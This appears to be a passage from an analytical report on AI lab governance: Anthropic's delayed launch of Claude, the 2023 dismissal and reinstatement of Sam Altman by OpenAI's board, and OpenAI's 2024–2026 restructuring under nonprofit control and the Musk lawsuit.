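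The timing of Claude's launch suggests that it was not quite ready in 2022. After ChatGPT came out on November 30, fear of starting a race was no longer a reason to wait, yet Anthropic took another fifteen weeks to launch. Singh reports that in the meantime it let a few partners test Claude, including Notion (workspace software), Quora (questions and answers) and DuckDuckGo (web search). Google, with far more staff, took sixteen weeks to open Bard, and Anthropic should have been much quicker than that if it had been holding back a finished product.

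Worry about a race probably best explains why Anthropic did not start preparing a launch in the summer, while the work of turning a research model into a product probably explains most of the wait after November. Without that worry, Anthropic would more likely have released Claude to a few business customers that autumn than reached a mass audience before ChatGPT.

### Three labs, three written promises

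| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant text | Charter's warning about a race without time for precautions | AI Principles and the 2021 rule on reviewing language models | Its purpose as a benefit corporation: developing AI responsibly |
| Main motive for holding back | Did not hold back | Reputation and accuracy | Fear of starting a race |
| Public launch | November 30, 2022 | March 21, 2023, to some users | March 14, 2023 |

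OpenAI had the clearest written warning about racing and launched first. Anthropic acted on the same fear but had no written commitment to keep a strong model private. Its May 2021 funding announcement, quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, set out a plan to build more capable systems and "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people", so an early Claude launch would not have broken that promise.

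The decision to hold back Claude does not meet the strict definition of commitment-driven restraint, because no known public promise required it. The founders held back because of beliefs that had also led them to leave OpenAI and found a new company, so their promise and their decision had the same cause. Von Stein found the same pattern among governments that signed a treaty they already meant to obey. A private promise could change the conclusion about Claude, and some people believe that Anthropic made one.

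### The dispute over the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that its largest version, Opus, beat competing models on most of the common tests. Perrigo wrote that by some measures it was the most capable system available to the public. Several people in AI safety were dismayed because they thought Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time.

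The most prominent was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors. After talking to Amodei, he believed that there was a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front to keep its safety research relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. Another employee reportedly said that this idea was widespread inside the company in 2022.

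Anthropic's defenders replied that it had never publicly made such a promise. Some doubted that any company would raise money by telling investors it planned to build a worse product than its rivals. Critics pointed to reports that Amodei had told other investors he hoped for a lead that competitors could not close. They thought he must have misled one of the groups. One reply was that both statements could be true, because a lab can have the best model without releasing it.

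Anthropic's conduct was consistent with the supposed promise for a while. The first Claude, launched on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-4, was weaker than GPT-4, and so was Claude 2. Whether Claude 3 broke the promise depends on the word "meaningfully", since some observers thought it only matched GPT-4 or beat it slightly. But anyone could use that word to excuse a series of small advances.

The public written record contains no promise to stay behind the frontier. The closest is a 2023 essay in which Anthropic said it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" and had waited for the gap between its model and publicly available ones to narrow. The same essay gave reasons for working on the most advanced models and said that Anthropic planned to make commitments that outsiders could check. Anthropic made such commitments in its safety policy later that year, which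 tied releases to safeguards but did not limit how far ahead of rivals the company could be.

Amodei and his colleagues probably gave some listeners the impression that Anthropic would not lead, since several people independently remembered it. They are much less likely to have meant it as a binding promise. Either way, what they said had little force by March 2024, because nobody had written down what would count as breaking it, and the company could say it had only been describing its plans.

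Anthropic has since moved further from its 2022 reasoning. In 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism). Yet in 2022 the company had held Claude back with no assurance that anyone would follow. Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. In 2024 many people in AI safety still saw the decision to withhold Claude as proof that Anthropic would put safety before money. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the AI safety movement.

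### The price of waiting

Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo estimated the cost at billions of dollars. Neither explained how to calculate the cost, and calculating it from recent sales gives an enormous range.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Anthropic's investor page lists $17.0 billion for the third quarter alone, and Mowshowitz puts growth in that quarter at 45%. Suppose that launching in September 2022 instead of March 2023 had put the whole business permanently six months ahead. Two more quarters of growth at that rate would multiply third-quarter revenue by 1.45 × 1.45, or about 2.1, bringing it to about $36 billion. The delay would therefore have cost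 Anthropic roughly $19 billion that quarter.

That figure is an upper limit and almost certainly far too high. More than two years after the first launch, Anthropic was earning only about $200 million a month. Its sales then grew fourteenfold in a year, but that growth came too late for a six-month head start in 2022 to be the likely cause. Later and better models, business customers and access to computers are more plausible causes.

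The lowest estimate of what Anthropic lost by holding Claude back is close to zero. OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT subscriptions until February 2023, so an early Claude would have brought in little money directly. The main loss, if there was one, was the chance to become the chatbot that most people tried first and kept using. Nobody can say how likely Anthropic, with 50 employees, was to succeed. Google's Bard failed to overtake ChatGPT despite Google's billions of existing users, but Bard also came out after ChatGPT.

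Investors do not seem to think the delay did lasting damage. In a funding round in May 2026 they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic might have overtaken OpenAI sooner if it had not waited, but it also benefited from its caution. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win large business customers, and the story of the chatbot it held back was part of its reputation for safety.

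## OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, 2023

OpenAI's managers released ChatGPT in November 2022 without first telling the board of directors. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He had the job back in less than five days. The directors ran a charity whose stated purpose was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and they could remove the head of one of the world's most valuable startups without asking its investors. Some people think they dismissed Altman to protect that purpose. Others think they had stopped trusting him for reasons that had little to do with AI safety.

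For more than two years, outsiders had to judge the episode from a short public statement, a law firm's summary and leaks. In April and May 2026, most of the people involved testified in Musk's lawsuit. The court later dismissed his claims because he had filed them too late. The witnesses were under oath, but they were recalling events two and a half years old, and few were neutral. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, have both since founded AI companies. Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

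### A board that investors could not replace

OpenAI's 2019 restructuring left the original charity in control of the new company that raised money and sold products. Investors bought a claim on the company's profits but got no vote on the charity's directors, who chose their own successors. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no seat on the board. On its website, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

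David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit corporation has no owners and that its directors owe their loyalty to its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. He said that one of their main jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and that they may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, but OpenAI had described the board in much the same way. In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called advancing the mission and preserving the Charter's principles the board's "fundamental governance responsibility". It also said that the independent directors held no equity in the company, so they had no money of their own to lose by upsetting investors.

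| Director | Position in 2023 | Part in the dismissal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and his seat | Chief executive again within days, director again in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | Lost his seat, then quit | Returned as president |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted to dismiss | Lost his seat, left OpenAI in May 2024 |
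| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted to dismiss | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to dismiss | Resigned from the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at CSET | Voted to dismiss | Resigned from the board |

Four votes were enough to remove Altman only because three directors had left earlier in 2023. On the previous nine-member board, a majority took five votes. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until Altman's allies no longer dominated the board.

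### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday, November 17, the directors told Altman he was fired and published a short statement of their reasons. They said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its ability to do its job, and that they had lost confidence in him. They gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They expected Brockman to stay on as president, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people had followed him, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

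At a staff meeting that day, an employee suggested that the board had carried out a coup. Sutskever reportedly replied that the board had done its duty to the nonprofit's mission. McCauley later testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

Over the weekend, the remaining directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that they had met Anthropic about it. In his 2025 deposition, he said he did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the merger, the other directors were more open to it, and the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger led by Anthropic would have resembled the Charter's promise to assist a rival close to AGI, but nothing in the testimony shows that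 the directors had that clause in mind, and nobody was claiming that Anthropic was close to AGI.

Murati had meanwhile begun trying to rehire Altman (Fortune, 2023). On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming service Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella later told a jury that Microsoft was also prepared to hire much of OpenAI's staff. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from going to Google or Musk's xAI.

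On Monday, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. By the evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed. The petition against Project Maven never drew more than a small fraction of Google's staff. Sutskever also signed the OpenAI letter, although he was still a director and was therefore demanding his own resignation. According to Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and threatened to quit unless the board resigned.

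Shear, the interim chief the board had just appointed, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board would have three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman formally resumed the job on November 29, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats. The new board promised an independent review of what had happened.

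### Why the staff signed

Most employees had money at stake. When the board dismissed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, around three times its value early that year. If the company collapsed, their shares might be worth nothing.

Some employees signed for reasons other than money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. According to a trial report on SarkariForms, she understood at the time that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Sutskever similarly testified that he backed Altman's reinstatement to keep the company from being destroyed, though he did not withdraw what he had said about Altman's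 honesty.

Murati had complained about Altman for some time but still wanted him back. She pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully and thought that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The letter is therefore poor evidence of what employees thought about the board's complaints. Because of Microsoft's offer, they were deciding whether OpenAI would continue to exist, and an employee who distrusted Altman could still prefer OpenAI under him to a company with a principled board and no staff.

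### What the directors held against him

Toner testified that no single incident led to the decision. "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior'", she said, referring to Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to the board's oversight. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she said one starting point was when Sutskever confided his own concerns about Altman.

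Sutskever put those concerns into a 52-page document for the independent directors, writing that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. In the 2025 deposition, he said he did not send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. In May 2026, he told the jury that Altman's behavior did not help with any "grand goal", including building safe AGI.

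The board's case against Altman had several parts, only some of which involved safety. One part was the release of ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch "without any semblance of board communication". Toner said she first learned of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. OpenAI's managers presented ChatGPT as a research preview and did not foresee how popular it would become, which may explain why they thought it too minor to report. Even so, the board had a duty to oversee the arrival of AGI, and it was not told about the most important product launch in the company's history.

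A second episode was more directly about safety. OpenAI had an internal safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared one model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, to skip that review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Musk's lawyers asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had misled others about the need for one. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. His opinion applies only if those assumptions are true, which the trial did not settle.

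Zilis was also uneasy about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion startup in which Altman and Brockman had invested. They had disclosed their stakes to the board, but the deal was still relevant to the Charter's promise about conflicts of interest. Zilis had left the board before the dismissal, and it is unclear how much weight the remaining directors gave to Helion.

Most of what lawyers read aloud from the memo in Sutskever's deposition concerned office politics, such as who would run research and claims that Altman had played people off against each other. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people they described, and said it had not occurred to him. He had not known firsthand whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety review, or whether Altman was for or against reviewing it. He said he had since learned how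 important firsthand knowledge is. The directors relied heavily on the memo, most of which came from Murati, who did not want them to dismiss Altman.

McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018, cautiously optimistic about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. That structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, because directors who meet a few times a year can't inspect a model themselves and must rely on what managers tell them about its risks. By 2023, she said, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

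Toner may also have had a more personal reason. She had co-written CSET's October 2023 brief on costly signals, which contrasted the rush that followed ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. Altman objected to a director criticizing the company in print. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that he had found the brief inappropriate, had discussed Toner's removal with Altman, and at one point had supported removing her. Toner was therefore voting on a chief executive who wanted her off the board. But that would explain only her vote, and Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal since long before the dispute over the brief.

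### The law firm's conclusion

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of about a page in March 2024 and kept the full report private.

WilmerHale concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because their relationship with him had broken down and they no longer trusted him. According to OpenAI's published summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the speed of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The lawyers also found that the November statement had accurately described the board's reasons. The directors had believed they were solving a management problem and had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilize the company.

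The firm criticized the directors for rushing the dismissal, not warning the company's main partners, and neither making a full inquiry nor giving Altman a chance to respond. It found that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss a chief executive, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This leaves open whether they were right to dismiss him, because a board with discretion may dismiss someone it is not obliged to dismiss. Altman's supporters could nonetheless read the last phrase as clearing him.

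The committee that oversaw the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. They had good reason to want a result that let the company move on, and they released only a summary. But the summary is not especially favorable to Altman. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). If the committee had wanted only to vindicate Altman, it could have left out both that remark and the finding that the November statement was accurate.

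Others who favored Altman's return described the dismissal similarly. Shear, whom the old board had appointed, wrote within days that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Nadella said he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons and suspected "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and testified that the board told him only that he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz reported. He said he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson, and when Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, he answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

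### Trust as part of the mission

Most of the testimony fits WilmerHale's conclusion. Neither Toner nor McCauley said the directors dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous model or to slow the company down. Shear, who had publicly argued for slower AI development, said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's products. The directors did not give up any product or deal, so the dismissal was not commitment-driven restraint in the strict sense.

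But WilmerHale separates safety from trust too sharply for a board like this one. If Murati's account is right, the problem with GPT-4 Turbo was that Altman had misreported whether the model needed checking, which would have been just as serious if the model were harmless. A director could truthfully tell WilmerHale that no safety problem had prompted the vote, and still have voted to dismiss Altman because she could no longer tell whether there was one. Sutskever's remark to staff about the board's duty supports this reading, since he made it on the day of the dismissal, before anyone had to defend the decision in court. It is weaker evidence, though, because he could be expected to say the same thing to angry staff whatever the reason for the vote.

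Had the same complaints reached the board of an ordinary company, it would very probably have kept Altman, perhaps with a warning and a stronger chairman. Such a board would also have had reasons to dismiss an executive who misled it, but investors would have chosen some of the directors, Microsoft might have had a seat, and by November 2023 the company had tripled in value in a year. The nonprofit's legal form almost certainly made the dismissal possible. The chance that concern for the mission was the main motive is closer to even, because the memo and the public statement focus on honesty and management, and the clearest statements linking honesty to safety came later, from directors who had been heavily criticized.

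### Could the directors have made it last?

Nadella told the jury that the episode was "amateur city". In his deposition, Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. The directors had been discussing Altman for weeks, and Sutskever had been considering his removal for a year, yet they had prepared only a few lines of public explanation and had no successor who was committed to the decision.

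The board's most obvious mistake was relying on Murati without securing her support. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and was the board's choice to run the company, but within two days she was working to bring him back. If the directors had asked her beforehand whether she would stand by the decision, they would have learned whether they had a successor.

The directors could also have explained their decision. Murati, Nadella and Shear all asked for reasons and did not get satisfactory ones. Publishing even two or three documented examples would have given doubtful employees something to weigh against the risk of collapse. But most of the documents had come from Murati, who could have been identified from them, and the directors had not verified them. An outside inquiry before the vote, like the one WilmerHale later carried out, could have solved both problems. It would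 have taken weeks, though, and Sutskever feared that Altman would use any warning to stop the process.

Advance notice to Microsoft would have carried a similar risk. On the Monday after the dismissal, Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). If the board had consulted him, he might have helped find a successor, or he might have warned Altman. If the board had needed to ask its largest investor before dismissing the chief executive, it would already have lost much of its independence.

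The directors' main difficulty was that they controlled the charity but not the staff or the computers, and better preparation would not have changed that. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so staff could leave for Microsoft at once. Microsoft also supplied the computing power that OpenAI's models ran on, and Nadella testified that it would keep its position in the technology even if OpenAI imploded. Everything the charity needed to pursue its mission could therefore move to a company without that mission, and the directors had no legal way to prevent it. Executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible under the Charter, which puts humanity's interests above the company's survival, but few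 employees could accept it without knowing what Altman had done.

The directors would perhaps have had a one-in-three chance of keeping Altman out if they had documented an inquiry, chosen a loyal successor and explained their decision publicly on the first day. The employees' letter needed nearly everyone's signature to be convincing, and its signers included people who cared about what the board was supposed to protect, such as Campbell. If 300 of the signers had held back, Microsoft's offer would have seemed much less of a threat to OpenAI's survival. But Altman had recruited many of the staff himself, and the share sale would still have been pending.

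### What it cost

OpenAI lost very little. Altman told staff, in the company's announcement of his return, that it had not lost a single employee or customer. The consequences fell mainly on the people who had voted against him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats, and Sutskever left the company the next May, as Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Sutskever testified that he left because he had a new research idea better suited to a new company.

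The old board did win some concessions. Altman came back without a board seat and did not regain one until the review was complete, more than three months later. The new directors tightened the conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and created a committee to look after the mission. The charity also kept its legal power to dismiss the chief executive.

Replacing the directors probably did more than those reforms to change how the board would use that power. The first new members had backgrounds in software, economics and running a company. Campbell testified that she worried they did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors they replaced. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had broken up Campbell's team and another, which studied how to keep advanced AI under human control. About half of her team left the company. No testimony shows that the old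 directors would have saved those teams. Those directors had struggled to learn what was going on in the company even when they had the votes to dismiss its chief executive.

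## OpenAI's nonprofit keeps formal control, 2024 to 2026

After the events of 2023, OpenAI's charity could still appoint and remove the people who ran the business. A year later, its new board proposed giving up that power, but dropped the proposal within five months. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity was incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could enforce the founding commitment to nonprofit control from outside the company. Musk tried to enforce the same commitment as a donor and lost.

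### The plan of December 2024

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would get shares at a fair valuation and hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

OpenAI explained that it needed more money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but by 2024 large companies were putting hundreds of billions into AI. OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at that scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The existing arrangement capped their returns and, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, gave them no share of the profits from AGI. OpenAI did not write that investors insisted on ending the nonprofit's control, though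 "less structural bespokeness" could include that.

Altman was considering ending the nonprofit's control before ChatGPT existed, and well before the board dismissed him or the funding problem of 2024 arose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's lawsuit, wrote in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022. One objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", presumably the risk that regulators would find a charity enriching private investors.

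### Objections and reversal

Former employees quickly objected. Brundage warned of "red flags" and feared that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would leave the business too free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen estimated that OpenAI's nonprofit should receive at least $30 billion for giving up control, The Markup (2025) reported. Buyers usually pay extra for the power to run a company, and a charity may not give away something valuable.

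In April 2025, nonprofit and labor groups petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan, arguing that OpenAI had let its charitable assets be "diverted for private profit". Fortune (2025) also reported that twelve former employees had taken their objections to the federal court hearing Musk's case. Two weeks after the petition, more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, asked both attorneys general to intervene (Goldman, 2025).

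On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The business would still become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit caps. Altman and the chairman, Taylor, both credited the reversal to civic leaders and to talks with the two attorneys general. OpenAI had reason to flatter the officials because it still needed their goodwill, but Delaware's account is similar. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and from Bonta.

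The critics' arguments probably persuaded OpenAI less than the officials' power did. Ten days after the reversal, the company's lawyers still told Bonta in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". Musk's lawsuit may also have added pressure, though OpenAI was unlikely to credit him for its change of mind. In March, Gonzalez Rogers had refused to block the conversion because it was a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. But she also wrote that if they had, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs".

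Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published the plan, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI needed the officials not to object, because few investors would buy shares in a company that a state might sue to dismantle.

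### What the attorneys general obtained

The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and held 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued that stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

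The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, so it does not depend on the 26%. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an article by an advocate who had campaigned over the restructuring, noted that the Foundation would still control the board if it sold its whole equity stake. The main terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed:

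- While it holds Class N stock, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give that stock up.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests.
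- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but may attend all of the company's board meetings.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state.

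Bonta can't veto any of the changes on the last list, but he can use the 21 days to prepare a lawsuit, and the Foundation must pay for the experts he hires to review the changes. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI had made many of these promises in blog posts, which it could rewrite on its own. California can now sue to enforce them as terms of an agreement, without proving that the directors breached their duties to the charity.

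The Charter also gained a little legal weight. OpenAI agreed that the company would publish it as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, and Delaware obtained a similar commitment. The Charter includes a promise to assist a rival close to AGI, which Altman left out of his 2026 principles. If OpenAI abandons that promise, an attorney general could now ask whether it is keeping its word, though neither state wrote the promise into its own terms.

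Some of what Bonta obtained had little to do with the mission. OpenAI's first commitment in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California, and the preamble discusses jobs and tax revenue at length. An elected official bargains for voters as well as for a charity's beneficiaries, and a company can offer voters some benefits at little expense.

### A legal constraint or control in name

OpenAI would almost certainly have carried out the December plan if it had been an ordinary company, because no attorney general would have had a charity to protect. Its managers had announced the change and defended it. The founders had written the promise into the charity's legal purpose ten years earlier, and both the company and the officials credited their talks for the reversal. This case is stronger evidence than the earlier ones that a promise changed a decision, although OpenAI gave way to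 people who could take it to court rather than restraining itself.

According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan, the original proposal would have created an entirely separate nonprofit doing philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. The final terms let the nonprofit choose the company's directors and stop a model. The safety rule also protects directors from stockholders. Directors of other public benefit corporations must weigh lost profit against the public purpose, but an OpenAI director who blocks a release on safety grounds must not consider lost profit at all.

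Critics who call the nonprofit's control nominal point first to the overlap between the two boards. At the closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal of Altman is a counterexample, but it was reversed within days, and D'Angelo is the only director who voted for it and still remains.

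OpenAI said it shared directors between the nonprofit and the company to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because the 2023 board had struggled to find out what managers were doing, and directors who sit on both boards should know more. But as company directors they also have to weigh stockholders' interests in every decision that does not concern safety or security. In 2019 OpenAI had promised to put its whole mission ahead of investors' returns, but the company's directors are now required to do so only on safety and security.

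By September 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors. All but two also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, a newly appointed AI safety researcher. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* treats Christiano's appointment as meeting the minimum. It clearly met Delaware's condition that two directors serve only the nonprofit. California's condition was that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter serve only the nonprofit. Taken literally, this required OpenAI to move an existing director off the company's board, but it appointed a newcomer instead. Bonta may well have been satisfied with that.

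The same critics point to deals that benefit insiders. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares. OpenAI had promised in its Charter to minimize such conflicts of interest.

### What happened to the profit caps

The second complaint concerns the nonprofit's share of the returns. Under the 2019 structure, investors and employees would receive returns up to a cap, which OpenAI testified was "north of $250 billion" in total, and the nonprofit would receive everything above it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company, and the other shareholders' returns are no longer capped.

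Which arrangement is better for the charity depends on how much the company earns. Suppose that investors and employees took the first $250 billion and the charity took the rest. If the company paid out $200 billion in total, the charity would have received nothing under the old deal and $52 billion under the new one. The two are equal when the total, P, satisfies

P − 250 = 0.26 × P

which gives about $338 billion. At $1 trillion the charity would have received $750 billion under the caps and receives $260 billion now. The calculation ignores the warrant, which could add to the Foundation's share, and future share sales, which would reduce it.

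The caps had also been loosening. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it agreed to invest in 2019, $12 billion on the $2 billion it invested in 2021, and $60 billion on the $10 billion it committed in 2023. The $60 billion cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. With a total cap of $1 trillion instead of $250 billion, the old deal would be better for the charity only if the company paid out more than about $1.35 trillion.

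Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressed that the Foundation now has money to spend before AGI arrives, and announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. That is a gain if AGI is far off or never very profitable. But the founders created the caps in case AGI produced enormous wealth, most of which they thought should go to humanity. If that happens, the charity will have given up most of what it was promised. The attorneys general accepted this exchange, and Bonta's agreement rested on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit.

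Every owner of OpenAI now holds the same ordinary stock, as OpenAI had said investors needed. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025). Investors accepted the nonprofit's right to choose the directors once their own returns had no limit, so keeping the nonprofit in control seems to have hindered OpenAI less than its December argument implied.

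### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024. The jury considered claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent, and argued that he gave it on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. An expert for Musk attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to those gifts. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and undo the for-profit structure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

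Musk's best evidence was from 2017. That September, he told his co-founders he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent similar assurances. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He was writing for himself, so the notes are good evidence that at least one founder doubted the promise while Musk was relying on it. Musk's own position was awkward because he had suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla.

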